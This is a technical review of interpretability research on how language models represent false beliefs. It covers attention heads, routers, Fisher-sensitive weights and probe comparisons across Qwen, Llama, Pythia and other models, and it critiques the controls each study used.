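Sahin and colleagues wrote belief and photograph versions of three stories, about a food truck, a woman who dyes her hair and a library book. They wrote a third version in Python code, with no scene. In Python, `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of the list `a`, so a later change to `a` leaves `b` as it was. The line `b = a` gives the same list a second name, called an alias, so `b` changes along with `a`.

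| Task | Outdated version | Up-to-date version | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice leaves before the truck moves | Alice sees the truck move | Where would Alice go to find it? |
| Photograph | Taken before the move | Taken after the move | Where does the photograph show it? |
| Code | `b = a.copy()`, then `a[1]` changes | `b = a`, then `a[1]` changes | What is `b[1]`? |

The researchers call a belief, photograph or copy *diverged* when it keeps its original value after the world changes. They patched each attention head of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct individually at the final token, and repeated some of the experiments on Gemma-2-27B-it.

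Their pairs of prompts vary whether a belief matches reality separately from the answer. For example, the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane behind Alice's back in one story, and from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue in front of her in the other. The answer is Elm Avenue both times, but her belief is false in the first story and true in the second. If a head encodes whether her belief is true, copying its output from the second story into the first should push the model towards Juniper Lane, which is the truck's current location in the first story but the right answer to neither prompt. In other pairs, either only the answer changes, or both the answer and the truth of the belief change.

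### Heads for divergence and heads for retrieval

In Qwen, the heads that mattered when only divergence changed were mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48. Those that mattered when only the answer changed were in later layers, 36 to 46. The two groups shared five heads in the belief task, and the scores of all 1,920 heads in the two conditions correlated at 0.21.

If the model first detects divergence and then retrieves the answer, a head's score when both change should roughly equal the sum of its divergence score and its answer score. This sum correlated with the measured scores at r = 0.98, compared with 0.81 for the divergence scores alone and 0.72 for the answer scores alone. In Gemma, the correlation for the sum was 0.99. When the researchers shuffled the heads within each layer, the correlation never rose above 0.45, so the fit doesn't merely reflect which layers are active.

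The addition is only approximate. The best-fitting formula for Qwen multiplies the answer scores by 0.79, and the errors are larger for heads with larger effects. Most heads have scores near zero, so a few dozen strong ones largely determine these correlations. The researchers also patched heads one at a time, so we can't infer from the fit what would happen if both groups changed at once.

If the model detects false beliefs with the same heads it uses for old photographs and copied lists, the scores should be similar across all three tasks.

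| Tasks compared | Correlation when only divergence changes | Correlation when only the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and photograph | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Belief and code | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Photograph and code | 0.85 | 0.72 |

On divergence, belief resembles code even more than it resembles photographs, although the code contains no people or story. This is strong evidence that the machinery is not tied to the familiar plot of a false-belief test. The retrieval heads are also general, since their scores for belief correlated at 0.91 with their scores on stories in which the question is only where an object is now.

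A correlation of 0.76 means that the two sets of scores share about 58% of their variance, which leaves room for differences. For belief, 49 heads passed the significance test for divergence, but only 19 did for photographs, so at least 30 heads passed only for belief. This doesn't show that those heads are specific to belief, because the threshold was higher for photographs and the researchers do not report testing the difference between the tasks head by head. But those heads would be a sensible place to start looking for ones that are.

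### Moving the signal between tasks

Similar scores show that the same heads matter, but the heads could still carry a different signal in each task. To check, Sahin and colleagues took 22 divergence heads chosen on the belief task and computed the average difference between the heads' outputs on diverged and non-diverged prompts, separately for beliefs, photographs and code. They used each of these three differences as a direction to steer the model on all three tasks. They then measured how far steering moved the logits from the correct answer towards the other one, beyond the effect of adding a random vector of equal size.

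| Source of the direction | Effect on belief prompts | Effect on photograph prompts, relative to their own direction | Effect on code prompts, relative to their own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | +20.9 logits | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | +23.2 logits | 100% | 39% |
| Code | +15.6 logits | 23% | 100% |

The photograph direction moved belief answers at least as far as the belief direction did, and the code direction moved them three quarters as far. These are large effects, since a shift of 20.9 logits multiplies the odds of the other answer by about a billion. Pushing the opposite way reversed the effect. Assigning the same directions to the wrong heads moved the answers by at most one logit either way.

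Transfer to the other tasks was weaker. The code direction had only 23% of the photograph direction's effect on photograph prompts. Part of the gap may come from the method, because the researchers fitted each task's own direction on the same prompts they used to test it, which gives it an advantage. But that advantage would have to be very large to explain the whole gap, so the three tasks probably share only part of a signal.

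Another experiment on the belief stories examined how the signal reaches the answer. On false-belief stories, 26 late retrieval heads gave 11.5% of their attention to the old location and 3.5% to the current one. When the researchers subtracted the average difference between false-belief and true-belief activations from the residual stream just before those heads, the heads attended more to the current location. Adding the difference on true-belief stories had the opposite effect.

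The answers changed much less than the attention did. Accuracy on false-belief stories fell only from 96.9% to 94.2%, about as much as with a random push. On true-belief stories it fell from 92.9% to 64.4%, while a random push lowered it only to 85.8%. Restoring the retrieval heads' original queries while keeping the push undid 21% of the logit shift on false-belief stories and 58% on true-belief stories. The signal seems to work partly by directing attention, but much of its effect comes from something else.

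### Outdated or first-mentioned?

In all the belief and photograph stories, the old location comes first and the current one second. A head that signalled "use the first location" would therefore look exactly like a head that signalled "this belief is outdated". Sahin and colleagues acknowledge this problem and address it with the code task, where they can change the order.

In 144 short programs, they varied which list element the question was about and added filler before and after it. They checked which programs produced similar outputs in the divergence heads. The similarities closely followed whether the program made a copy or an alias, with a correlation of 0.85 for heads chosen on code and 0.78 for heads chosen on the belief stories. No measure of position had a correlation above 0.30. They also aligned each pair of programs so that the correct answer was at the same position in both.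 Patching the divergence heads still worked, with effects about 89% to 99% as large as without the alignment.

These two tests control for the answer's absolute position, but not for its order of mention. Even in the aligned programs, the copy keeps the first value in the program and the alias takes the second. The pointers that Prakash et al. describe encode order of mention, so a pointer to "the first value" could pass both tests.

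One more experiment counts against that explanation. Each program contained a copy and an alias of the same list, and some questions were about an element that never changed, so both lists gave the same answer from the same original line. The heads' outputs still separated copy from alias. However, the experiment measured similarity and did not intervene on the model, and the outputs in these programs followed token position even more closely than the distinction between copy and alias.

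In the experiment, the signal also marks the whole list as a copy, even where the copy and the original agree, which suggests that it does not track whether each value is out of date. The equivalent for Alice would be a signal that she missed something, whether or not what she missed is relevant to the question.

Adding a flashback to the stories could break the link with order. The text could begin with the truck on Juniper Lane and then mention that Alice had seen it on Elm Avenue before the move.

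### A shared slot for colors

Steele and colleagues wanted to know where in the model a believed value and the true value are represented separately. A typical text states that Anna believes the cup is blue and that in reality it is red. The model then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The researchers randomise the order of the two values, so a preference for whichever value comes first cannot explain their results.

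The researchers used an optimisation procedure, distributed alignment search, to find a small set of directions that carry the color into the answer. To find out whether two kinds of question share machinery, they fitted the directions on one kind and tested them on the other. A transfer score of 1 means the directions control answers to the second kind as fully as answers to the first, and 0 means they do no better than random directions.

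The researchers first compared asserted and derived beliefs. In base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, directions fitted on one kind also controlled the other (transfer of 0.74 to 0.97). For both kinds, the models apparently store the color in the same place, which the researchers call a value slot. Transfer was less even in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.89 from derived to asserted beliefs but only 0.47 the other way.

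Asserted and derived beliefs reach the slot by different routes. In Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B, what an observer saw affects a derived belief but rarely an asserted one. Steele and colleagues conclude that the text supplies an asserted belief directly, while the model computes a derived one through a lookback. But changing what the observer saw alters only the text, so it can't show where in the model that extra step happens.

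The second comparison was between belief and reality. Directions fitted on what Anna thinks moved the answer about the real color by 89% to 95% of their own range, and directions fitted on reality did much the same for belief. OLMo-2-7B, a third type of model, was slightly lower in one of these two tests, at 85%. The slot therefore seems to hold "blue" rather than "blue according to Anna".

Yet the probe on the color word in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct distinguished belief from reality perfectly in every layer from 1 to 28. A researcher who probed only that word would probably have taken it for the place where the model separates the two.

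### Routers at the question

Steele and colleagues found the separation at the last token of the question instead. They took activations from a second text, which stated a belief about a different object in a different color, and copied a small part of them into a question that the model would normally answer with the true color. In 100% of cases, the model then gave the color that Anna believed in the original text, not the color from the second text. The copied part, which the researchers call a router, had therefore switched the question from reality to belief without carrying a color.

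A second router switches questions from belief to reality. The two routers point in nearly unrelated directions, and substituting one for the other produced at most 20% of the right router's effect in most tests and never more than 28%. In the one model where the researchers tried it, a belief router fitted on "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", so it isn't specific to that verb.

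To check that the models normally use these routers, the researchers also removed them from otherwise unaltered runs. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router lowered accuracy on belief questions from 95.6% to zero, and removing the reality router lowered accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2.2%. The answers moved towards the competing color. Removing random directions or the router for the other question type had little effect. The results were similar in Qwen2.5-7B, although its accuracy started much lower, at 60% for belief and 77% for reality.

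This is better evidence of normal use than the steering results, but one control failed on the Qwen models. Copying in a belief router when the question was already about belief should have changed nothing, but it disrupted some answers. The texts in these router experiments also state the belief outright, so the model never has to work out from what Anna saw that she is mistaken. The results therefore do not show whether the same router selects a belief that the model had to infer.

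### Paintings, memories and hypotheticals

A belief router could be specific to minds, or it could handle any context in which an object differs from how it really is. For example, a cup might be blue in reality but green in a painting, in the past or "if things were different". Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested the second possibility in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*. Many theories of meaning treat these contexts separately because they follow different logical rules. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier proposed instead that people handle all of them with a single operation, which opens a "mental space" and fills it with values.

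The researchers fitted directions on one kind of context and tested them on the others, in three models of about 3 billion parameters. On a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is full control, the average transfer was 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. They had decided in advance that 0.7 or more would count as a shared mechanism. Qwen and Falcon only just passed, and some individual runs fell below 0.7.

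Belief did not stand out from the other contexts. Directions for belief and for hypothetical situations transferred to each other slightly better than is usual for contexts of different types. Only painting stood out, because its directions transferred less well to other contexts. This is in some tension with the strong effect of photograph directions on belief answers in Qwen2.5-14B, since painting is the context in the set most similar to a photograph. The models and tasks differ, so neither result refutes the other.

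The fitting procedure rewards directions that carry over the other text's color, so some of this transfer could come from the color itself and not from the type of context. In a separate test with paintings, the copied text had a different color, and that color appeared in at most 13% of answers. This makes color a less likely explanation for the transfer with paintings, but the other contexts need the same test.

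Combined contexts complicate the idea of a single router. "Alice used to believe the cup was blue" uses the same value slot as her present belief, but the router for her past belief had no effect on questions about her present belief, and vice versa. The same was true of a painting of a photograph. So directions fitted to separate "not reality" from "reality" seem to work for many contexts, while directions fitted to separate two unreal contexts may be specific to each. In the companion paper, Steele and colleagues leave open whether simple contexts such as belief and painting also have separate routers. Researchers could test this with a text that gives one color for Anna's belief, another for a painting and a third for reality.

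In the companion paper, the researchers could change the color that Qwen2.5-3B reported in every case without changing the conclusion it drew from that color under a simple sorting rule. In Falcon3-3B, the conclusion changed about half the time. Directions that control how a model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" might therefore not change its prediction of what Anna will do.

### Searching for units that prefer beliefs

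Other researchers have used false photographs in the opposite way, to look for parts of a model that respond more to beliefs than to photographs. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, compared activations on ten false-belief and ten false-photograph stories in 11 language models. They then zeroed the 1% of units that responded most strongly to the belief stories relative to the photograph stories. Accuracy on three theory-of-mind benchmarks fell no further than when they removed random units or the units that responded least. It fell further when they removed units chosen for their response to hard arithmetic.

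Ten stories of each kind are very few. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) used 100 for each condition in *On Emergent Social World Models*. One of their controls is an old bus schedule that still shows the previous departure time. Across 20 models, removing the selected units lowered accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks slightly more than removing control units did. Removing the selected units also lowered accuracy on tasks about what speakers mean beyond their literal words and on tracking where objects are. The drop in object tracking fits the idea that belief questions rely on general machinery for following changes.

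*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports a weak preference for beliefs in a model with a brain-like spatial layout. The units selected for responding more strongly to false beliefs than to false photographs separated the two by only 0.15 on a standard measure, compared with 1.39 for units that respond more strongly to sentences than to meaningless words. A preference also doesn't show that the model needs those units to answer.

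### One process or several?

In the accounts based on lookbacks, divergence heads and routers, a signal at the end of the question determines which value the model should use, but the value itself comes from elsewhere. The accounts differ over what the signal represents.

| | Lookbacks | Divergence heads | Slot and routers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What selects the value | A pointer based on order of mention | A signal that a belief, photograph or copy is outdated | A router for belief or for reality |
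| Order of the competing values | Varied | Old value first | Random |
| False beliefs | Only in the BigToM tests | Inferred from the story | Stated outright in the router tests |
| Non-mental comparison | None | Photographs and code | Paintings, past and hypothetical contexts |

The divergence signal, the router and the lookback may be parts of one process. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the divergence signal determines whether the model uses the old or the current value, and that a lookback then retrieves it. Steele and colleagues think their router may be close to the pointer in a lookback, but note that they changed the residual stream and not the attention heads' queries. To test the link, researchers could switch the router, record how the retrieval heads' queries change, and insert only those queries into an untouched run. If the answer also switches, the router works by changing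 where the heads attend.

A different experiment would separate the router from the divergence signal. A router depends on whether the question is about Anna's belief, while a divergence signal depends on whether that belief is out of date. Suppose Anna wrongly believes the cup is blue when it is red, and the question is what she thinks. While the model processes this text, researchers could replace some of its activations with those from a second text, which has the same question but in which Anna's belief is true. Replacing only the router's output should leave the answer at "blue", because both questions are about belief. Replacing only the divergence heads' output should change it to "red". If both swaps gave "red", the two accounts would probably be describing the same signal. Qwen2.5-14B is the obvious model to use, because all three groups have already studied a version of it.

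Finding shared machinery does not rule out components used only for beliefs, as Sahin and colleagues acknowledge. They patched heads only at the final token, after the model had read the whole story. By then, the model may already have inferred that Alice missed the move because she was out of sight. A photograph story doesn't require this inference, because it states whether the picture was taken before or after the move. Any machinery for inferring what people can perceive would act at earlier tokens, which they did not patch.

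The stories are also too simple to require the model to track much about a particular person. With two locations and one character, knowing that the belief is outdated is enough to identify the answer. Suppose instead that the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane and then to Oak Street. Alice sees only the first move and Ben sees neither, so both have outdated beliefs, but Alice would look on Juniper Lane and Ben on Elm Avenue. The model now has to connect each belief to its owner. Two photographs taken at different times would pose the same problem without involving any minds. A component that the model needed for Alice and Ben but not for the photographs would be much better evidence of machinery specific to belief.

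## Locating the neurons, heads and parameters involved

Researchers have three main ways to look for a component specific to belief in a model. They can record the value of each unit (a single number in an activation vector) while the model reads true-belief and false-belief stories, and keep the units whose values differ between the two. They can rank the model's weights by how much its answers to belief questions depend on them. Or they can remove or alter a part of the model and test which abilities get worse.

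Each method has limits. A unit's activation can differ between two kinds of story without influencing the answer. A weight can rank high because every task that involves reading a story depends on it. If removing a component makes the model fail, that component may have computed the belief or only passed on a word that later layers needed. Removal can also miss an important component if others compensate for its loss.

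### Units that respond to false beliefs

Jamali, Williams and Cai (2023), in *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models*, compared activity in GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon and Llama models with up to 40 billion parameters. They followed a method used in recordings of single neurons in the human brain. Their 76 stories were arranged in pairs that had similar wording and asked the same question. In one false-belief story, Ned leaves while a photo develops and does not know that the wind has blown an apple from a tree to the ground. In the true-belief version, he sees the apple fall.

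The researchers averaged each unit's value over the words of the question, then applied the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one group tend to rank above those in another. They counted a unit as responsive if p was below 0.05. In Falcon-40B, the share of responsive units peaked at 6.3% in layer 25, and no units were responsive in the earliest layers. The peak share averaged 3.9% across models with at least 12 billion parameters and 0.6% across those with 7 billion or fewer.

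The 6.3% is close to the roughly 5% of units that a threshold of 0.05 normally lets through by chance, but far fewer should pass here. The two versions of each story share most of their words, so units with no real preference have very similar values in both groups. A better baseline is the control in which the researchers shuffled the words of each story. Shuffling significantly lowered the share of responsive units in the large models but not in the small ones.

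They also trained a logistic regression on all the units in a layer to predict whether a story involved a true or false belief. Accuracy on held-out stories averaged 75% for the large models and 67% for the small ones, with a high of 81% for Falcon-40B. Shuffling the words lowered accuracy to 55%. The small models' activations carried some information about the type of story, even though these models answered false-belief questions no better than chance.

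All these results are correlational. Jamali and colleagues present the decoding as a way to examine a causal relationship, but decoding doesn't change anything in the model. The label also records only whether Ned is mistaken, not where he thinks the apple is, and other details of the stories vary with it. In another pair, Charles's wallet falls on the floor in the false-belief version, while nobody touches it in the true-belief version. A unit that tracked whether the wallet had moved would respond differently to the two versions. Shuffling doesn't rule this out, because a scrambled story no longer describes a fall.

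### Ranking weights by sensitivity

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the weights on which theory-of-mind answers depend most. They wrote stories about moved objects and mislabeled containers. For each story, they calculated the gradient g_i for every weight i, which measures how quickly the model's error on the last word changes as that weight changes. A weight's score is its average squared gradient over N stories:

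F_i = (1/N) Σ g_i²

The average squared gradient for weight i, written F_i, is one entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. In a well-trained model, the gradients from different examples roughly cancel out, and a small change δ to the weight raises the average error by about ½·F_i·δ². If the gradient is +2 on one story and −2 on another, the average is zero but the average square is 4, so the weight still counts as sensitive.

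Weights that matter for all language would also score high, so the researchers calculated the same scores on ordinary web text and dropped any weight that ranked near the top there too. They then replaced each weight still selected with the average of the unselected weights in its matrix. They tried selections of up to 0.005% of each matrix and reported the size that lowered theory-of-mind scores most. The headline figure of 0.001% would be about 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion.

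The test has two kinds of false-belief story and six kinds of true-belief control. The results below are averages of the published scores within each group.

| Model | False-belief stories | True-belief controls | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 57% → 26% | 63% → 57% | 6.14 → 7.46 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 78% → 80% | 55% → 42% | 8.30 → 8.25 |
| Qwen2-7B | 39% → 39% | 73% → 51% | 7.14 → 7.70 |
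| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% → 19% | 73% → 52% | 6.85 → 8.12 |
| Average of all 14 models with rotary encoding | 41% → 32% | 63% → 50% | |

Altering the weights more than halved false-belief accuracy in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B, false-belief accuracy held steady and only control accuracy fell. Across the 14 models, false-belief and control tasks each lost about a fifth of their starting accuracy. Some controls also require the model to track what a character learned, but accuracy fell by about 8 points even on stories in which nobody moves the object. The altered weights therefore don't seem to be specific to false beliefs.

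Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word in ordinary text. It rose by about a fifth in the two models whose performance on false-belief tasks fell most, though Wu and colleagues call the increases marginal.

Altering the same number of randomly chosen weights had almost no effect, but this control did not match the size of the change. The sensitive weights were notably larger in the query and key matrices than elsewhere, and replacing a large weight with the average is a bigger change than replacing a typical one.

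### Word position and the use of context

Wu and colleagues connect the damage to rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which many current models use to represent word order. RoPE groups the numbers in a head's query and key vectors into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query q at position i and a key k at position j, each pair then contributes

q·R((j − i)ω)·k

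to the attention score, where R is a rotation and ω is the speed at which that pair turns. The score therefore depends on the distance between the tokens and not on their absolute positions. A pair that turns by a thousandth of a radian per token has barely moved after 100 tokens, so its contribution depends mostly on content. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) provides evidence that models use fast pairs to attend to particular positions and slow pairs to attend by meaning.

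The sensitive weights cluster around the pairs with the largest query and key values. Changing them increased the average angle between queries and the key of the text's first token from 66.5 to 69.2 degrees. Many heads direct most of their attention to that token, which seems to absorb surplus attention. A wider angle lowers that token's score, so some of the attention spreads to other words. One head that had attended to words such as "the" and "of" began attending to commas.

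It is less clear that the model lost track of position. RoPE's rotation had changed the angle to the first token by only 0.11 degrees, so most of the attention to that token did not depend on RoPE's positional signal. The largest values also tend to be in the pairs of dimensions that RoPE rotates slowly, which are used more for matching tokens by meaning than by position.

Wu and colleagues also had the models repeat passages of up to 100 tokens, and most did worse after the change, especially on longer passages. They call this a test of contextual localisation, the ability to locate words in the text. But the score counts how many of the original tokens appear anywhere in the output, so a model could repeat the words in the wrong order and still get full marks.

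Most models also lost accuracy on MMLU. They lost more on subjects such as business ethics and moral scenarios than on global facts and high-school mathematics. The researchers take this difference as a sign of a link to theory of mind.

Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, suggest a broader explanation. They disrupted the unusually large query and key values that RoPE produces. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 81.3% to 15.1%, and models that had always found a passkey hidden in a text almost never found it afterwards. Neither task requires reasoning about beliefs. Recall of stored facts fell much less. If the sensitive weights help to produce these large values, changing them would make the model worse at finding and using details from the story, and that alone would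 harm its false-belief answers.

Wu and colleagues found no comparable set of weights in Jamba-1.5-Mini, which doesn't use RoPE. Its average score rose from 61.8% to 63.4%. But Jamba also combines attention layers with Mamba layers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RoPE.

A journal version, *How large language models encode theory-of-mind*, appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in August 2025. In Stevens Institute of Technology's announcement, one of the researchers says that models form internal "beliefs" by using patterns for tracking word positions. Neuroscience News' *AI Models Form Theory-of-Mind Beliefs* calls the weights a "small, specialized subset". The journal abstract gives little support for "specialized", since it reports that changing these weights also impairs contextual localisation and language understanding.

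### Belief heads in Pythia and OLMo

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that proposes and runs interpretability experiments. In one project, the system used three kinds of prompt to look for attention heads that help a model keep a fact separate from someone's mistaken belief about it.

| Type | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | The 2026 World Cup final is held in… | New Jersey |
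| Personal belief | A sentence giving James's mistaken belief that the venue is Los Angeles, then "In reality, the final is held in…" | New Jersey |
| Attributed belief | The same sentence about James, then "James thinks the final is held in…" | Los Angeles |

"Personal belief" here means what the model itself accepts as true, so these prompts are factual questions that come after someone has made a mistake. The model has to give the correct answer a higher probability than the alternative, and guessing would score 50%.

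For Pythia-1B, Mechanist calculated Fisher scores separately for each type of prompt and added up the scores of the weights in each head. It excluded heads that were strongly associated with world knowledge, then set the outputs of the remaining top candidates to zero.

| Heads set to zero | Attributed belief | Personal belief | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 78% | 7.96 |
| One head in layer 4 | 34% | 71% | 8.05 |
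| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | 100% | 21% | 8.23 |

Removing random heads, or the same number of random weights, had little effect. Each targeted removal severely damaged one ability and left the other mostly intact, a much cleaner separation than Wu and colleagues found.

The scores of 34% and 21% are below chance, so the model was favouring the wrong answer rather than guessing. Without the three later heads, it usually gave the answer attributed to James even when the question was about reality. These heads apparently help the model give the stored fact instead of the answer in the prompt.

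The layer 4 head could simply be copying from the prompt, which states James's belief in almost the same words as the question. But if it always favoured copying, removing it should have made questions about reality easier, and accuracy on them instead fell from 78% to 71%.

The researchers found similar heads in other models. For attributed belief, one head was enough in each model where they could locate the function. This head was in layer 5 of Pythia-2.8B and layer 2 of both OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. For personal belief, OLMo-1B had three important heads, while Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B each needed 25.

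In Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the head for attributed belief is in layer 0, the first layer. It receives only the tokens' initial vectors, so it cannot read a belief the model has already computed. It more likely gives later layers information they need about the words.

Pythia's developers published copies of the model from throughout training, so Mechanist could also test when these heads became important. It measured accuracy with and without them from step 2,000 to step 143,000. Accuracy on attributed belief was already high at step 2,000, while accuracy on personal belief improved later and more gradually. Removing the personal-belief heads eliminated those later gains, which supports the claim that the heads and the ability developed together.

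The timing matches less closely for attributed belief. Accuracy was high from the start of this period, but removing the layer 4 head hurt performance more as training continued. The model apparently came to depend more on this head for a task it could already do. The early accuracy also fits the copying explanation, because a model can copy a statement from the prompt before it has learned the fact that contradicts it.

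Mechanist then used a small classifier to identify the type of question and amplified the corresponding heads. On new facts, accuracy rose by 8.8 percentage points in Pythia-1B and 3.5 in Pythia-2.8B. The largest gain, 15.3 points, was in Pythia-410M, where the researchers had not found a clean localisation. Amplifying heads can therefore improve answers even in a model where the heads don't form a clearly separate mechanism.

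### Comparisons that would show specificity

Researchers need to compare the effect of removing the suspected part with the effect of removing other parts of equal size, preferably ones whose removal changes the activations by a similar amount. In a study by Tsvilodub and colleagues, removing the units that responded most to mental-state stories lowered theory-of-mind performance by 0.25 on the scale of their statistical model, but only 0.06 of that drop was beyond the effect of removing an equal number of the least responsive units. About three quarters of the drop was therefore not specific to the selected units.

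Perplexity can miss a loss of general language ability because it averages over every word, and many words are easy to predict without retrieving a detail from earlier in the text. A head could be essential for that retrieval and still barely affect the average. A better check would be to have the model repeat a passage or answer plain questions about the same story.

Tsvilodub and colleagues found no credible loss on two language benchmarks, but this doesn't show that language ability was unaffected. They estimated a loss of 0.13, with a plausible range from a gain of 0.10 to a loss of 0.35, which includes losses larger than the one they found for theory of mind.

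The most informative comparison is with a closely matched task that involves no minds, like the photograph and code tasks Sahin and colleagues used. For Mechanist's heads, the prompt could be "The brochure lists Los Angeles as the venue. According to the brochure, the final is held in…". If removing the layer 4 head damaged this answer as much as the one about James, the head would not be specific to belief. Wu and colleagues could rank weights on stories about outdated photographs and exclude those that also ranked high there, instead of relying on web text alone.

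Even if removing one part of the model hurts performance more on the belief task than on the brochure or photograph task, the belief task might just be harder and so easier to disrupt. If researchers also found another part whose removal hurts performance on the brochure or photograph task but leaves belief answers intact, difficulty alone could not explain both results.

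## Comparing models by size and training

The models in these studies differ in size and training. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word of ordinary text, produces a base model. Developers then usually add supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers to instructions, and often preference training, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. The result is called an instruction-tuned or chat model. Probes tend to read a character's belief more accurately from larger models and from tuned ones, but some of that advantage can come from how researchers make the comparison.

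### Making a fair comparison

Researchers often summarise a model by its probe accuracy at the best layer, which favours deep models. Pythia-70M has 6 layers and Llama-2-70B has 80, so the larger model has many more chances to score well by luck. If no layer carries any information, scores on a 200-item test set will vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If the layers also varied independently, the best of 6 would average 54.5% and the best of 80 would average 58.6%. Neighbouring layers tend to score alike, so the real advantage is smaller, and researchers can avoid it by choosing the layer on a separate set of stories. Averaging over all layers instead penalises a model for the layers before it computes the belief.

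Wider models also have an advantage because their probes have more weights. The residual stream has 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M and 8,192 in Llama-2-70B, so a linear probe on the larger model has sixteen times as many weights. It can fit more accidental patterns and is more likely to find a chance combination of "Noor saw the swap" and "the statement is true". One remedy is to project every model's activations onto the same number of principal components before fitting the probe. Another is to repeat the probing on a copy of each model with random weights, which has the same shape but has learned nothing.

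Bortoletto and colleagues gave every probe the same penalty on large weights. This penalty can have less effect in models with larger activations, because their probes need only small weights. Rescaling the activations to a common spread and choosing the penalty for each model on separate stories would make the comparison fairer.

Prompt format is harder to equalise between base and chat models. Chat models are trained on conversations with special markers around each turn, while base models are trained on ordinary text. Plain text is an unfamiliar format for the chat model, but adding the markers changes the last token, which is usually where the probe reads the model's activations. Researchers can report results for both formats.

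Small differences between scores near 100% can also reflect large relative differences in error rate. A rise from 95% to 99% removes four fifths of the errors, while a rise from 60% to 64% removes only a tenth.

### Twelve Pythia and Llama-2 models

Bortoletto's group compared two model families that differ in size, tuning and amount of pretraining text.

| Models | Parameters | Training after pretraining | Pretraining tokens |
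|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M, 410M, 1B, 6.9B, 12B | None | 300 billion |
| Pythia-chat | 6.9B | Supervised | 300 billion |
| Llama-2 | 7B, 13B, 70B | None | 2 trillion |
| Llama-2-chat | 7B, 13B, 70B | Supervised and preference | 2 trillion |

Even the smallest Pythia does well on the oracle label, so only the protagonist label is useful for comparing sizes. On that label, Llama-2-13B scores 80% and Pythia-12B scores 60%, although they are nearly the same size. The researchers think the gap is probably due to Llama-2's much larger amount of pretraining text. But Llama-2 also came out after BigToM, so its training data could include BigToM's stories, which are not in Pythia's public training data.

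Within each family, accuracy rose with size. For the base models, the researchers fitted

accuracy = a + b·ln(number of parameters)

so that each doubling in size adds the same number of points. For the Llama-2 chat models they fitted a straight line, in which each extra billion parameters adds the same number of points.

| Models | Trend | Fit | Models in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Logarithmic | R² = 0.98 | 3 |
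| Llama-2-chat | Linear | R = 1.0 | 3 |
| Pythia | Logarithmic | R² = 0.96 | 5 |

These fits are weaker evidence than they seem. If size had no effect, three scores would still fit a curve as closely as the Llama-2 base models do about 9% of the time. The straight line is even less informative, because 7 and 13 billion parameters are so close together compared with 70 billion that fitting it is almost the same as joining two points. The Pythia trend is unlikely to be due to chance, since the same calculation gives a probability of about 0.3%, but it ends well below the 75% baseline for this label.

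Tuning made a large difference in the smaller models, with reported improvements over the base versions of 29% for Llama-2-7B-chat and 26% for Pythia-6.9B-chat. At 70B the improvement was marginal, either because tuning matters less in large models or because the base model had little room left to improve.

The 26% gain for Pythia is odd. The tuned 6.9B model did about as well as Pythia-12B, so it scored about 60%. If the gain is 26 percentage points, the base model scored about 34%, far worse than guessing, and some of the gain would just be recovery from overfitting. If the gain is relative, the base model scored about 48%. Either way, the tuned model is still below 75%.

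The Llama result is stronger. Llama-2-7B-chat beat the 13B base model, which scored about 80%. If the chat model's gain over the 7B base model was 29 percentage points, the 7B base model scored at most 71%.

Higher decodability doesn't guarantee better answers. Without steering, Llama-2-70B did much better than its chat version on forward belief stories, but the chat version did better on backward belief, 52% to 32%. Tuning changed these answers a lot but barely affected how well a probe could decode the belief.

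### Supervised or preference training?

These gains don't isolate the effect of preference training, because the Llama chat models had both supervised and preference training, while the tuned Pythia had only supervised training. The difference between 29 and 26 can't be attributed to preference training either, because the two models also differ in their pretraining and fine-tuning data.

A proper test of how training affects a model's representation of a character's beliefs would probe the same model with the same stories after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training. OLMo 2 has public checkpoints from all these stages. A search of recent papers found no study that tracks this representation across such a series of checkpoints.

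*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares base, supervised and fully tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but it tests plain statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" rather than the beliefs of other agents. The direction that separates true from false statements stayed much the same across versions, and the direction from one version could steer another. The direction for refusing harmful requests changed more. The supervised and fully tuned versions of Llama came from different projects, so they are separate branches from one base model, not successive stages of training.

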